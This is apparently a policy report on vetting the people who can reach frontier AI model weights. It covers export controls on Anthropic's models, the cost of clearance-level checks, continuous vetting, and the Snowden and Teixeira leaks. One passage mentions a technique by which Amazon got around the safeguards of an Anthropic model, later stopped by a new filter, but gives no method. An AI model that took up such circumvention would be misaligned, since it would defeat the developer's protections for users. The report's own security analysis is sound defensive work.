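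The department relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, but it required licences for people of every foreign nationality. It made this demand in an "is informed" letter, which it normally uses to restrict a company's dealings with particular foreign parties. Just Security called the letter's breadth unprecedented.

On 26 June a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, as well as certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. The department withdrew all the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed in a post that deemed exports of the models no longer needed a licence (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Full access returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

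By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The remedy was therefore a change to the model's safeguards, and the government set no lasting rule on how a developer should vet foreign staff. The government could impose similar controls on the next model. The administration has since drawn up a wider framework for AI models, but Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that it had not been published by October.

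### The case for a nationality bar

According to Just Security, administration officials had considered barring foreign employees of American developers from the most advanced models before the June order, but industry opposition kept the idea out of an executive order. Banks and Grassley present the main evidence for a bar in their letter, though they do not propose one. They cite a 2025 report which found that China's Ministry of State Security targets ethnic Chinese people as a matter of national policy, and that those with relatives or money in China are especially vulnerable to pressure. They also cite the case of a Chinese national, formerly at Google, whom a jury convicted in early 2026 of stealing information about the company's AI work.

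Vetting at hiring cannot catch pressure that begins later, such as a threat against an employee's parent in China. The potential loss is also large, and the senators compare stolen weights to a finished product rather than a blueprint. War on the Rocks (2025) published a similar argument, that laboratories working towards advanced AI resemble private nuclear facilities more than ordinary companies.

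Barring people by nationality lowers N, the number of people with access in the earlier arithmetic, so it has some effect even if vetting catches nobody. But it fits the senators' evidence poorly, because a US citizen with parents in Shanghai is open to the same threat and would keep access, while a Chinese national with no remaining ties to China would lose it. A bar also works only if the employer knows who its applicants are. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors, in a filing before its stock-market listing, about people who apply for jobs under false identities.

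### The case for judging contacts and conduct

Just Security argues that employers should look at what a person does and whom they deal with. Its model is the arms export rules, under which nationality alone need not disqualify a foreign company's employee from handling American defence technology. The employer can instead screen for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. Clearance adjudicators ask much the same questions under Guideline B, once an applicant has met the citizenship requirement.

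The other argument is that if American developers stop hiring foreigners, or restrict what they can work on, some of the best will go to competitors. China is the main alternative destination for leading AI researchers, and it recruits them through state programmes such as Qiming, including people with no previous connection to the country. The restrictions could therefore send some AI knowledge to China, even though they are meant to keep it out.

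Just Security gives no data showing that contacts and conduct predict leaks better than nationality does, and the senators give none for the opposite view. A single conviction at Google proves that the threat is real, but it is weak evidence of how common the threat is among Chinese nationals or whether checking contacts would have caught the thief.

The harm from barring foreign nationals depends heavily on which jobs the bar covers. If a developer limited access to the weights to the low tens of people, as some of RAND's experts wanted, and barred foreign nationals only from those posts, most of its foreign researchers could keep working as before, and the talent argument would be much weaker. The June order covered any use of Anthropic's newest models, so if it had lasted, the company would have needed a licence before any of its foreign researchers could work with them.

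### Technology control plans

Defence contractors, chip makers and universities have employed foreign nationals under the deemed-export rule for decades, and they manage the risk with technology control plans. The Commerce Department looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Most employees get the access their work requires, and the employer restricts access only for the few who would need a licence.

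An AI developer would have to adapt the usual plan. Most companies can protect controlled information by recording who opens which file. An AI model can produce such information on request, for example when an employee tests how much it knows about chemical weapons, so Just Security recommends that developers log what staff type into internal models and what comes back. It would also match the screening to the access:

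- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists.
- People who use unreleased models or run weapons-related tests would go through a review of their foreign contacts.
- The few who could move raw weights or disable safeguards would face the closest scrutiny, with a detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting and criteria adapted from the clearance guidelines.

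A January 2025 rule placed export controls on some model weights, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. A plan that covers weights is therefore largely a precaution for now, although the June order showed that this can change quickly.

When a developer does need a licence, it must apply separately for each person and keep that person away from the controlled work until the application is decided. There are exceptions for nationals of partner countries but not for Chinese nationals, who are the largest group of foreign-trained researchers at the top of the field. If a model's output falls under the stricter arms rules, the government's policy is to refuse all licences for Chinese nationals. Developers may therefore have to keep Chinese nationals out of some weapons-related tests, so a vetting system based on contacts and conduct would still bar people from some work because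 of their nationality.

A private employer also has less freedom to investigate than the government. Most leading developers are based in California, where a company that hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate must disclose the nature and scope of the enquiry, get written consent and let the candidate request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because no one wants to give a suspected spy the evidence against them. The government offered developers help with vetting in a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive findings and send the company only a recommendation.

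## Could AI developers and hosts of restricted weights afford clearance-level vetting?

A leading AI developer could easily afford the fees for clearance-level vetting. Keeping a new researcher away from the weights for eight months would cost it much more than the investigation. A university or a website that distributes models may have thousands of applicants and little or no income from them, and would struggle with both the fees and the wait. These estimates exclude the many researchers who could not legally get a clearance, and assume that the government would sell investigations to private organisations at its own prices, which it does not currently do.

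### How many people would need vetting

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). OpenAI had about 4,500 in March and reportedly planned to reach about 8,000 within the year, according to Fortune (2026). Palazzolo's organisation chart, *OpenAI* (2026), still put the number at roughly 4,500 in July.

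No leading developer appears to have published how many of its staff can access model weights, and the figure may stay private. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that developers share their evidence on insider threats confidentially with regulators, because a malicious insider could exploit the details.

The estimates below therefore use groups of 50, 500 and 5,000 people. Fifty is somewhat more than the low tens that some of RAND's experts wanted. Five hundred would suit a developer that lets many of its engineers handle the weights, and 5,000 is roughly the whole company.

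A developer might vet everyone because it has secrets besides the weights. RAND points out in a later report that algorithmic insights, the discoveries that help a developer train better models, are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A developer can secure the weights on a few servers and vet the people who run them, but to protect its insights the same way, it would have to vet most of its researchers.

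Some of the people with access may work for other companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all supply Anthropic with computing power (Fried, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*). A developer that runs its models in a supplier's data centre has to count among the people with access any of the supplier's technicians who could copy the files.

### The fees

DCSA charges $5,890 for a Tier 5 investigation, so vetting 500 people would cost about $2.9 million and vetting 5,000 would cost about $29.5 million. If half of the 5,000 had lived abroad and needed enquiries there, at $990 each, that would add about $2.5 million.

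These are small sums for a company of Anthropic's size. It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports another $17.0 billion for the third quarter. Vetting 5,000 people would have used about 0.09 per cent of that combined revenue. Anthropic also spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half, or about $49 million a day, so the fees for the whole company would pay for around 14 hours of computing. Although Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter, it had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Fried.

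After the first round, the developer would pay mainly to vet new staff. Anthropic grew by about 4,360 people in 21 months, or roughly 2,500 a year. At that rate, fees would be about $15 million a year, plus a little more to vet replacements for people who leave. Continuous vetting for 5,000 people would add about $417,000 a year.

The vetting would strain the government's capacity more than the developer's budget. Five thousand cases equal about 3.5 per cent of the 142,800 Top Secret investigations DCSA carried out in fiscal 2025. Anthropic's current staff and an OpenAI workforce of 8,000 would together equal 9.3 per cent. Many of these cases would also take longer than average, because investigators would have to check years that applicants had spent overseas. If both companies applied in the same year, they could lengthen the wait for all applicants.

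### The cost of waiting

The cost of the wait depends on three things: what the person costs per year (S), how many days pass before they get access (D), and how much of their usual value they can provide through other work in the meantime (u, from 0 to 1). The cost per person is then:

S × (D ÷ 365) × (1 − u)

Suppose a researcher costs $500,000 a year, waits 243 days, as contractors' employees typically do, and can do nothing useful in that time. The wait costs about $333,000, or roughly 57 times the fee. The table shows how far two remedies reduce this cost. One is to give the researcher other work, assumed here to be worth 80 per cent of their usual output. The other is to grant access on a preliminary determination, which takes about 24 days for a high-risk position.

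| | Per person | 500 people | 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 5 fee | $5,890 | $2.9 million | $29.5 million |
| Idle for 243 days | $333,000 | $166 million | $1.66 billion |
| Other work for 243 days | $67,000 | $33 million | $333 million |
| Idle for 24 days, then preliminary access | $33,000 | $16 million | $164 million |
| Other work for 24 days, then preliminary access | $6,600 | $3.3 million | $33 million |

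A developer would incur the $1.66 billion cost only if it sent its entire staff home during the investigations, which no developer would do. Existing employees could keep their access while they were investigated, so only new recruits would wait. Most recruits could start on smaller models, published models, or tasks that use the weights only through an interface. With both measures, the wait would cost only slightly more than the investigation.

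Preliminary access saves money, but the developer risks giving a researcher about four months' access on the basis of record checks alone. If the researcher works on the developer's own systems, the developer can limit that risk by closing the account when the investigation turns up a problem, unless the researcher has already copied the weights.

The assumed salary is probably too low for the top companies. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, puts the cost of each employee at more than $100,000 a month. That fits EconoTimes's report that Anthropic spent $3.15 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026. Much of this is stock-based pay, which accounted for $1.9 billion of an increase of about $2.6 billion over the year before. At $1.2 million a year, an idle wait of 243 days would cost about $800,000, or 136 times the fee. The true loss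 could be higher, since a company presumably hires people whose work it values above their pay.

With staff this expensive, a developer should pay for faster vetting where it can. DCSA's priority service costs $471 more per case. Even at $500,000 a year, an idle day costs about $1,370, so the service would be worth buying if it saved one working day. DCSA's price list does not include how much time it saves.

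### Would the vetting be worth the money?

A developer that can afford vetting may still decide against it. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, estimates that a thief would save hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $500 million. The fees for vetting 500 people would pay for themselves if vetting lowered the chance of a theft by about 0.6 percentage points. If each person also sat idle for 24 days, vetting would have to lower it by about 4 points, and at 243 days by about 34. Few developers face a 34% risk of theft to begin with, so leaving staff idle that long would be a bad investment even if vetting worked perfectly.

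The $500 million is a guess, and the developer might lose less than the thief saves, because it would still have its own copy and perhaps most of its customers. The public could lose far more if the thief used the model for cyberattacks. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) see a case for the government to share the cost of the most demanding security measures, because companies left to themselves will spend too little. Each additional layer costs more, while much of the benefit goes to society.

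Their own survey suggests that experts consider vetting useful but not the first thing to spend money on. Leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked government-style background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness. The checks did not make the top ten for importance, which included several technical protections for the weights, such as tamper-resistant hardware.

### Security officers, premises and reluctant candidates

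Vetting also requires staff. Gekker and colleagues expect that developers will need security officers who understand clearance rules and adjudication, and that many companies will rely on outside firms for some of this work. Five officers at $250,000 each would cost $1.25 million a year. Their cumulative cost would exceed the one-off fees for 500 people in less than three years.

Secure premises could cost much more than vetting. A developer can vet its staff without changing its offices, but the government does not rely on vetting alone, and vetting protects little if engineers work on ordinary laptops in an open-plan office. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that developers would have to invest substantially in hardware, software, personnel and facilities to close their security gaps, but does not estimate the cost. If secure offices cost an extra $20,000 per person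 per year, 500 people would cost $10 million a year, more than three times their one-off vetting fees. Fifty people would cost $1 million a year. This is another reason to reduce the number of people with access to weights before vetting anyone.

Some candidates will refuse to answer questions about their debts, drug use or mental health, and a leading researcher can usually find another employer that does not ask. Nobody has measured how many would refuse. If 5 per cent of 500 people refused, and each position stayed vacant for six months, the developer would lose about $6.3 million of work, valued at a salary of $500,000 a year. That is twice the vetting fees. Those who refuse are not necessarily the riskiest. An honest candidate might refuse in order to keep a past depression private, while a recruit working for a foreign intelligence service would expect the questions and have answers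 ready.

Tighter access also makes research less open. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly restrictive personnel security can slow research and leave work dependent on a few individuals. A colleague who could quickly spot an error may not have permission to look at the model. This harm to research is hard to estimate in money, and it grows with the share of employees who need clearance for everyday work.

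A developer can afford clearance-level vetting for the people who handle the weights if it keeps that group small and does not leave recruits idle while they wait for clearance. For 500 people, fees, security officers and the cost of a well-managed wait would total about $7.5 million in the first year, excluding premises and lost candidates. The fees would still be minor if the developer vetted the whole company, but it would have to ask intrusive questions of thousands of people, many of whom never work with the weights. It would do better to limit full investigations to the smaller group and use lighter checks for everyone else.

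### The danger of keeping the files

An organisation that vets people thoroughly ends up with a detailed record of their weaknesses. In July 2015 the Office of Personnel Management announced that hackers had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. About 19.7 million of them had applied for an investigation, and most of the rest were applicants' spouses or partners. The hackers also took about 5.6 million people's fingerprints, which the victims cannot change. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect.

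A developer's collection of vetting files would be much smaller but could be more useful to someone trying to steal a model. A foreign intelligence service that obtained it would learn which engineers had money problems or relatives abroad, and could combine this with their job titles to choose whom to approach. The vetting would then have increased the insider risk it was meant to reduce. The files would also name relatives and referees. If each form listed twenty other people, 5,000 forms would cover up to 100,000 of them.

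The developer can avoid most of this danger by having another organisation investigate and send back only a decision. It would then have to trust that organisation's security, and the OPM theft shows that even a government agency may fail to protect such files. Whoever holds the files can reduce the risk by deleting answers they no longer need.

### Model hubs and universities

A model hub is a website from which people download models. Some models on hubs and university servers are available only to approved applicants. If 5,000 people applied in a year, the fees would be $29.5 million, the same as for a developer's entire staff, but the host would have to pay them again every year as new people applied.

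It is unclear who would pay for the vetting. A hub that gives the weights away earns nothing from applicants, and a university would have to take the money from research. If applicants had to pay, those from well-funded laboratories would go ahead, but many others would drop out, however honest they were. The developer could afford it, but could also save the money by not sharing the weights. The government already pays for contractors' investigations and might pay to vet applicants whose research it considered important, but it is unlikely to pay for everyone.

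Hosts could reduce the cost by accepting each other's vetting decisions. A researcher who used five restricted models over five years would then need one investigation and five years of continuous vetting, costing $6,307 in total, or about $1,260 per model. A host could also apply the need-to-know rule first and investigate only applicants who need the file itself. If one in ten applicants did, the fees would fall to $2.9 million a year.

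The wait is a bigger obstacle than the money. Meta announced its restricted model LLaMA on 24 February 2023. Someone who applied that day and needed 243 days of vetting would have had an answer in late October. Meta had already released a successor, Llama 2, in July, and almost anyone could download it.

Published models have since come closer to the best restricted ones. In August 2025 OpenAI compared gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it was about to publish, with its best closed model on questions about practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the open model scored only 1.2 percentage points lower. Once an equally capable model is free to download, vetting people for the restricted one protects very little. Long waits for vetting make sense only for models that will stay well ahead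 of published ones for years, or that have an unusual and dangerous ability.

Preliminary access does not solve the problem for a host that hands out copies. The same paper stresses that a developer cannot withdraw or monitor weights once people have downloaded them. If investigators found something alarming in the fourth month, the host could only ask the researcher to delete the file. The decision to approve someone is therefore the host's last chance to prevent a leak, so a host depends on vetting more than a developer does, but it has less money and time for it.

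Alternatively, a host could let outsiders work with the model while keeping the weights on its own machines. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) recommends such structured access for outside evaluators, as one of several safeguards against leaks. It warns that developers may lack staff with the skills or time to set it up. An engineer at $500,000 a year costs as much as 85 Tier 5 investigations, so a host with more than 85 new users a year would spend less on the engineer than on vetting them all, leaving aside the cost of running the model. Users could also start within days. Some research requires the weights themselves, such as testing an unusual way of retraining the model, and the host could reserve full vetting for the few dozen people doing that work.

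Most hubs and universities cannot afford clearance-level vetting for every applicant. It could work for a small group of applicants whose research justifies the delay, if a developer or a government paid for it.

### A doctoral student

A student who needs restricted weights for a thesis faces the same $5,890 fee on a much smaller income. That is about 15 per cent of a $40,000 annual stipend, so a supervisor's grant or the university would almost certainly have to cover it. Vetting a student who grew up abroad might cost another $990.

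The effect of the wait depends on how much of the degree relies on the model. A 243-day wait is about 13 per cent of a five-year doctorate, and a student who applies in the first month can take courses and practise on published models until the decision arrives, though few students know that early which model they will want to study two years later. A six-month project or a summer placement in another laboratory would end before the student had access.

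A second team that wanted to check the student's results would also need its own clearances before it could repeat the experiment on the same weights. That could add another eight months, and the student may have graduated by then.

Clearance-level vetting is reasonable for a student only if most of the thesis depends on one restricted model and a sponsor pays for it. A student who needs the model for a single paper would do better to use a published model or access the restricted one through the host's own systems.

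## What does continuous vetting catch after a person is cleared?

Continuous vetting catches trouble that leaves an official record, such as an arrest, a lawsuit or a suspicious payment, often years earlier than the old system did. It covers a person's life outside work rather than what they do on their employer's computers, so it cannot detect someone copying files.

### Why agencies stopped reinvestigating people every five or ten years

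Until the early 2020s, agencies normally reinvestigated people they had cleared only at fixed intervals, about every five years for the most sensitive positions and every ten for others. If police arrested a Secret clearance holder in the second year and nobody reported it, her agency might not find out until the tenth. Each reinvestigation was also costly for the agency and a burden on the employee.

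ODNI's National Counterintelligence and Security Center began work on an alternative to reinvestigations years before the Trusted Workforce 2.0 reform started in 2018, according to Federal News Network's *'Trusted Workforce 2.0' ushers in new era of personnel vetting*. Investigators had pulled records by hand, but newer databases allowed software to do it. The early form, continuous evaluation, added automated checks between reinvestigations, and continuous vetting later replaced the reinvestigations.

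Agencies began enrolling people who hold national security positions in continuous vetting in fiscal 2020 and finished by the end of 2022, according to the Performance Accountability Council. By the council's count, newly scheduled reinvestigations then fell from 7,716 in January to March 2025 to 73 in April to June 2026, just before DCSA stopped selling them.

### What the checks cover

Continuous vetting has three parts: automated record checks, information held by the person's own agency, and further enquiries triggered by a date or an event. An official told Federal News Network that the checks had turned up arrests, foreign travel, changes in marital status, and financial and civil actions that people had forgotten to report. Cleared people are supposed to report such things themselves, so the checks also test whether they do.

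The automated checks produce an alert when a relevant record appears. The timing depends partly on how quickly a police force, court or lender files the record. An arrest or debt in another country may never reach an American database, which matters for AI researchers with lives in two countries.

Cleared people must still update their security questionnaire every five years. DCSA uses the new answers to keep the record checks accurate and to find people it needs to talk to, according to Executive Gov, a news site for government contractors. It also reports that intelligence agencies recognise each other's continuous vetting only to a limited extent, so some contractors may have to submit extra paperwork.

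The government is introducing continuous vetting in three versions, 1.25, 1.5 and 2.0, and later versions check more sources. People in national security positions are on version 1.5. The Performance Accountability Council expects to move them to 2.0 in fiscal 2028, if DCSA's delayed computer system is ready. Contractors' staff were due to start joining RapBack in March 2026. RapBack is an FBI service that uses stored fingerprints to notify agencies of new arrests. The council rates its own progress on managing risk as "Poor", mainly because of delays to improvements in continuous vetting.

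### One alert, from arrest to decision

Suppose police arrest the defence engineer from the earlier example for drunk driving, two years after she received her Top Secret clearance, and she tells nobody at work. The police send her fingerprints and the charge to a criminal database. The vetting system matches the new record to her and sends an alert.

Someone must first check that an alert is valid. An arrest record, for example, may belong to another person with the same name, or the cleared person may have already reported the arrest. Jamison (2026) reports in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* that reviews at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) take 13 days on average.

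If the alert is valid and serious enough, investigators gather the facts, for instance by getting the police report and interviewing her. An adjudicator then applies the same thirteen guidelines as before. The arrest raises concerns under Guideline G (alcohol) and Guideline J (criminal conduct), and her silence about it raises another under Guideline E (personal conduct). She might not lose her clearance over a single arrest followed by treatment, but hiding it makes her case harder. If the alert had been about a sudden debt, the adjudicator would have used Guideline F and asked what caused the debt and whether she was repaying it.

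According to Biometric Update, DCSA can work with her on the problem or, in some cases, suspend or revoke her clearance. Her agency can suspend her access while the case is open, and her employer can take her off classified work. Neither step is automatic, so she may keep reading Top Secret material until someone decides to stop her access.

Permanently revoking a clearance is slow because the employee has a right to contest it. Bureaucracy Times' *The Denial Was Final. The Removal Had No Owner* (2026) describes the steps for employees of US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the part of DHS that decides asylum and residence claims. The employee receives a proposal letter and has 30 days to respond. A formal decision follows, then a review by the agency's chief security officer, and then an appeal to a board of three senior officials.

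### How many people and how many alerts

A DCSA official told a government and industry committee in September 2026 that about 948,000 contractor employees were enrolled in continuous vetting, roughly a quarter of everyone enrolled. That implies a total of about 3.8 million people, the same figure Biometric Update gave for 2023.

Agencies have been slower to enrol people who hold "public trust" positions, in which they could damage confidence in the government but not national security. The Performance Accountability Council had aimed to enrol them all by September 2025, but the share enrolled was only 27 per cent in July to September 2025 and rose to 54 per cent in April to June 2026. The council plans to add low-risk positions by September 2027 and reach everyone a year later.

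Official figures for alerts are much less clear. The Performance Accountability Council charts the alerts that DCSA's staff sort each quarter but does not print the totals. The chart's scale stops at 180,000, so there were at most about five alerts per quarter for every 100 people enrolled. At that rate, an AI developer with 500 people under continuous vetting would have at most about 25 alerts to review each quarter, few enough for a small security team.

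DHS reported more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter, according to Jamison. DHS is only one department, so it must be counting something different, perhaps every raw match before anyone discards the duplicates and errors. It classed 92 per cent of its alerts as low risk, 6 per cent as medium and 2 per cent as high. Even the 2 per cent comes to more than 10,000 alerts, and nearly all of them must concern people who will never leak anything.

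The council also divides DCSA's alerts by whether someone had already reported the information to the government, but again it doesn't publish the numbers. It says only that the system continues to deliver useful, previously unknown information. The exact share of alerts with new information would be valuable, because an alert about an arrest that the employee has already reported adds almost nothing.

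No one appears to have published a count of how many people lose their clearances because of an alert. The Defense Department denied or revoked 1,810 clearances for all reasons in fiscal 2021, so alerts led to at most that many losses in the department that year, though enrolment in continuous vetting was still under way. Most alerts therefore probably end with the person keeping their access, which could mean that most of the problems were minor or that adjudicators are lenient.

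### Alerts waiting for an investigator

From April to June 2026, the number of alerts waiting for an investigator's follow-up rose from 9,000 to 27,000, or by about 200 a day. The Performance Accountability Council does not explain why.

The expansion to public trust positions is a more plausible cause of the queue's growth than the end of reinvestigations. Enrolment in that group jumped from 35 to 54 per cent in the same quarter, and the first check on a new person may turn up several years of unreported trouble at once. If that is the reason, the queue should shrink once everyone has joined, then grow again when low-risk positions are added. The end of reinvestigations cannot explain much of the growth, because only about a hundred were still being done each quarter. Agencies used these mainly to resolve serious problems found by continuous vetting, and that work had to go elsewhere.

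On 2 September 2026, LaToya Coleman, who runs enterprise security at the defence contractor ManTech, told the government and industry committee that unresolved alerts were preventing some employees from moving to new positions or programmes. She asked DCSA to publish expected processing times and to involve companies' security officers in resolving alerts. DCSA's representative replied that the agency was collecting more information on how it handles alerts and had trouble reaching some of the people concerned, Jamison reports.

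The official averages do not show this problem. According to the Performance Accountability Council, DCSA takes no more than two days on average to approve a vetted person's move within the Department of War. An employee with an open alert may wait much longer, but a small number of such cases would barely change the average.

The delay can also leave a risky person with access to the same secrets, if an open alert stops employees from changing jobs but does not affect their current access. An innocent employee can lose a promotion under the same rule. Contractors have also worried that agencies might withhold what continuous evaluation finds, according to Federal News Network. One proposal was to share the information with company security officers to use in their own insider-threat programmes. Agencies wanted employees to be able to appeal if anyone used it against them.

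### When nobody removes the person

Even a final decision against someone does not always remove them from a sensitive job. In September 2026 the DHS inspector general published an audit of USCIS, which has about 15,700 employees in its most sensitive positions. On 30 April 2025, 14 people were still in national security positions although officials had denied or revoked their clearance or eligibility for the job. Ten of them had stayed an average of about seven years after the decision, Bureaucracy Times reports.

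One was an asylum officer the agency hired in 2015. In March 2025 the appeals board upheld the officer's second denial since being hired, and the security office told the officer's supervisor in writing that the officer must leave the position. Three months later the officer was still in the same job. The inspector general found that DHS policy does not make anyone responsible for removing an employee once appeals are over and sets no deadline for doing it.

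USCIS called the draft audit "significantly flawed". It said eight of the 14 decisions were made before the current guidelines took effect in June 2017, at a time when it had little power to remove people whose jobs did not require a clearance. It also said it had barred the employees from classified information and sensitive duties, but the inspector general found no records of such restrictions. *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that DHS officials reject any suggestion that these people held their positions "for years without appropriate vetting".

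The failure is modest in scale. USCIS says that since June 2017 it has removed or reassigned 48 employees and another 52 left during a review or appeal. If those unverified figures are right, about six people stayed for every hundred who left or moved. Many of the decisions came before continuous vetting, so the audit does not test the alerts. Better alerts would not fix the weakness it shows, because in these cases the agency already had the information and had made its decision.

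A similar failure occurred among airport workers, who do not hold clearances. Newhouse (2026) reports in *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds* that auditors found the Transportation Security Administration had not enforced its own screening rules at about 20 airports, and that some workers kept active badges for months despite disqualifying notices. An AI developer could avoid this by giving one named person the authority to close accounts and a deadline for closing them.

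### Who would notice someone copying files?

Continuous vetting is only one way to watch people who already have access. The Performance Accountability Council treats insider-threat work as a separate field that complements vetting. That work draws on reports from colleagues and includes user activity monitoring, which records what people do on a computer system.

| | What it covers | What it may reveal | Would it show copying? |
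|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous vetting | Records of a person's life | Arrests, lawsuits, debts, travel | No |
| User activity monitoring | Actions on the employer's systems | Searches, downloads, file transfers | Yes, on monitored systems |
| Colleagues' reports | Behaviour that others notice | Grievances, boasts, unexplained wealth | Only if someone sees it |

User activity monitoring is the only one of these designed to detect copying, but it works only on systems that the employer controls, and someone has to examine the records. Engineers who run an AI model may copy its weights between servers as part of their normal work, so monitoring can catch a theft only if it looks different from an ordinary transfer. An alarm that comes after the weights have left the developer's systems is too late to contain them, so a developer also needs controls that can stop a transfer.

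Colleagues can notice things that no database contains, such as growing resentment or an interest in projects outside a person's job. But they may hesitate to report a friend, and a report helps only if a supervisor acts on it. Jack Teixeira, the airman who posted classified documents online, kept his access even though supervisors had warnings about him.

### Does continuous vetting close the gap?

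Supporters argue that continuous vetting fixes the main weakness of a one-off check, which is that people change after they pass it. Intelligence Community News' *Closing Insider Threat Gaps* makes this case, citing the insiders Chelsea Manning, Edward Snowden, Harold Martin and Reality Winner as proof that periodic reviews were not enough.

According to the Performance Accountability Council, the Defense Department reported that under continuous vetting it collects potentially adverse information three years sooner on average for Top Secret holders, and seven years sooner for Secret holders, than it did under the old system.

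These gains are larger than one would expect. If misconduct is spread evenly over a five-year interval, the average wait until the next reinvestigation is two and a half years, and over a ten-year interval it is five. The savings may plausibly have reached three and seven years because reinvestigations were running late (Top Secret cases took 411 days at one point during the backlog) or because people tend to get into trouble soon after an investigation (many Secret holders are young members of the armed forces). The department may also have calculated the savings in a way that makes the new system look better.

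Even if the figures are right, they measure how soon the government receives information, not how soon it acts or how many leaks it prevents. The four insiders' cases show that the old checks failed, but not that continuous vetting would have worked. To show that, its supporters would need to find a record from before each leak that would have set off an alert and led someone to suspend access in time.

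Continuous vetting should work best against people who sell secrets because they need money. Debts, lawsuits and suspicious payments are likely to leave records, and an agency that learns of a debt early can help the employee before a foreign intelligence service offers money. Continuous vetting may also deter some misconduct and give people more reason to report their own arrests, since they know the agency will find out.

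Continuous vetting is much weaker against someone who leaks out of conviction. Someone with strong beliefs about open AI models may have no debts or arrests, and their first illegal act may be copying the weights. In the earlier arithmetic, continuous vetting raises d, the share of would-be leakers whom vetting stops, only by catching people whose trouble shows up in records before they act.

Public social media posts might reveal some of these beliefs. Agencies are already allowed to collect these posts, but most have held back, partly because they lack the staff and expertise to review them, according to the ClearanceJobs Blog. Strong opinions are also hard to use as evidence. The blog found only two cases in one year in which the Defense Department's hearings office considered the guideline on allegiance. In one, a contractor who had shown an interest in the QAnon conspiracy theory and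 a militia movement still got a clearance.

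## How did Snowden and Teixeira leak with valid clearances?

Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira both held valid Top Secret clearances when they copied classified documents. Each had a technical job that let him read far more than his work required, and colleagues noticed odd behaviour in both men but did too little about it. Snowden's background investigation was also poor, and Teixeira's may have been. Even so, closer supervision and tighter computer controls would have limited both leaks more reliably than better vetting.

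Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists documents about American surveillance programmes in 2013. Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared intelligence about the war in Ukraine and other subjects with an online chat group in 2022 and 2023.

### Snowden's first clearance and his time at the CIA

Most of the official record on Snowden comes from the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016). The committee's staff worked on it for two years but interviewed neither Snowden nor his colleagues, to avoid interfering with a future trial. Instead, they spoke to officials who had read reports of interviews with the colleagues. Many passages are redacted in the published version.

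Snowden got his first Top Secret clearance in 2005 for a job at the reception desk of a University of Maryland research centre. The only unfavourable information investigators found came from a woman who advised against giving him access to secrets. A counsellor he had seen recommended him without reservation, and he passed a polygraph.

Snowden joined the CIA's staff in August 2006 as a communications technician and soon clashed with his managers. During his first overseas posting, a supervisor recorded six counselling sessions in seven months about his behaviour. He tampered with the agency's performance-review software and later travelled home against orders. In January 2009 the CIA opened a "fitness for duty" report on him, a check for medical problems that affect a person's work.

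The NSA knew none of this when it approved Snowden. A contractor, Perot Systems, sponsored him in March 2009 for a job on NSA systems. On 31 March the NSA checked the database that intelligence agencies share, found nothing against him, and approved him a week later. The CIA then added an entry to his record, but the database did not alert the NSA. The committee could not determine whether the NSA would have treated him differently if it had known.

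The entry did stop him once. In September 2010 Dell, which had bought Perot, tried to move him to a job supporting CIA systems, and the CIA refused him access. Dell put him on leave for three months, then found him a job that needed no clearance. By early 2012 he was working on NSA systems again.

### What the 2011 reinvestigation missed

Snowden was due for a reinvestigation in late 2010. U.S. Investigations Services (USIS), a private firm that worked for the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), finished it in May 2011 and reported nothing unfavourable. Its investigators had not confirmed his CIA employment or spoken to his CIA supervisors. They also had not checked his account of a past security violation that he had disclosed. The only character references they used were the two he had supplied, his mother and his girlfriend.

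Frank Montoya, then the government's senior counterintelligence official, reviewed Snowden's background check after the leak and found that it "did not present a comprehensive picture of Mr. Snowden", according to Government Executive's *Snowden’s Background Check Deemed Inadequate* (2013). ClearanceJobs' *Snowden's Background Check Found Lacking* (2013) adds that investigators failed to look into a trip to India that Snowden had not reported.

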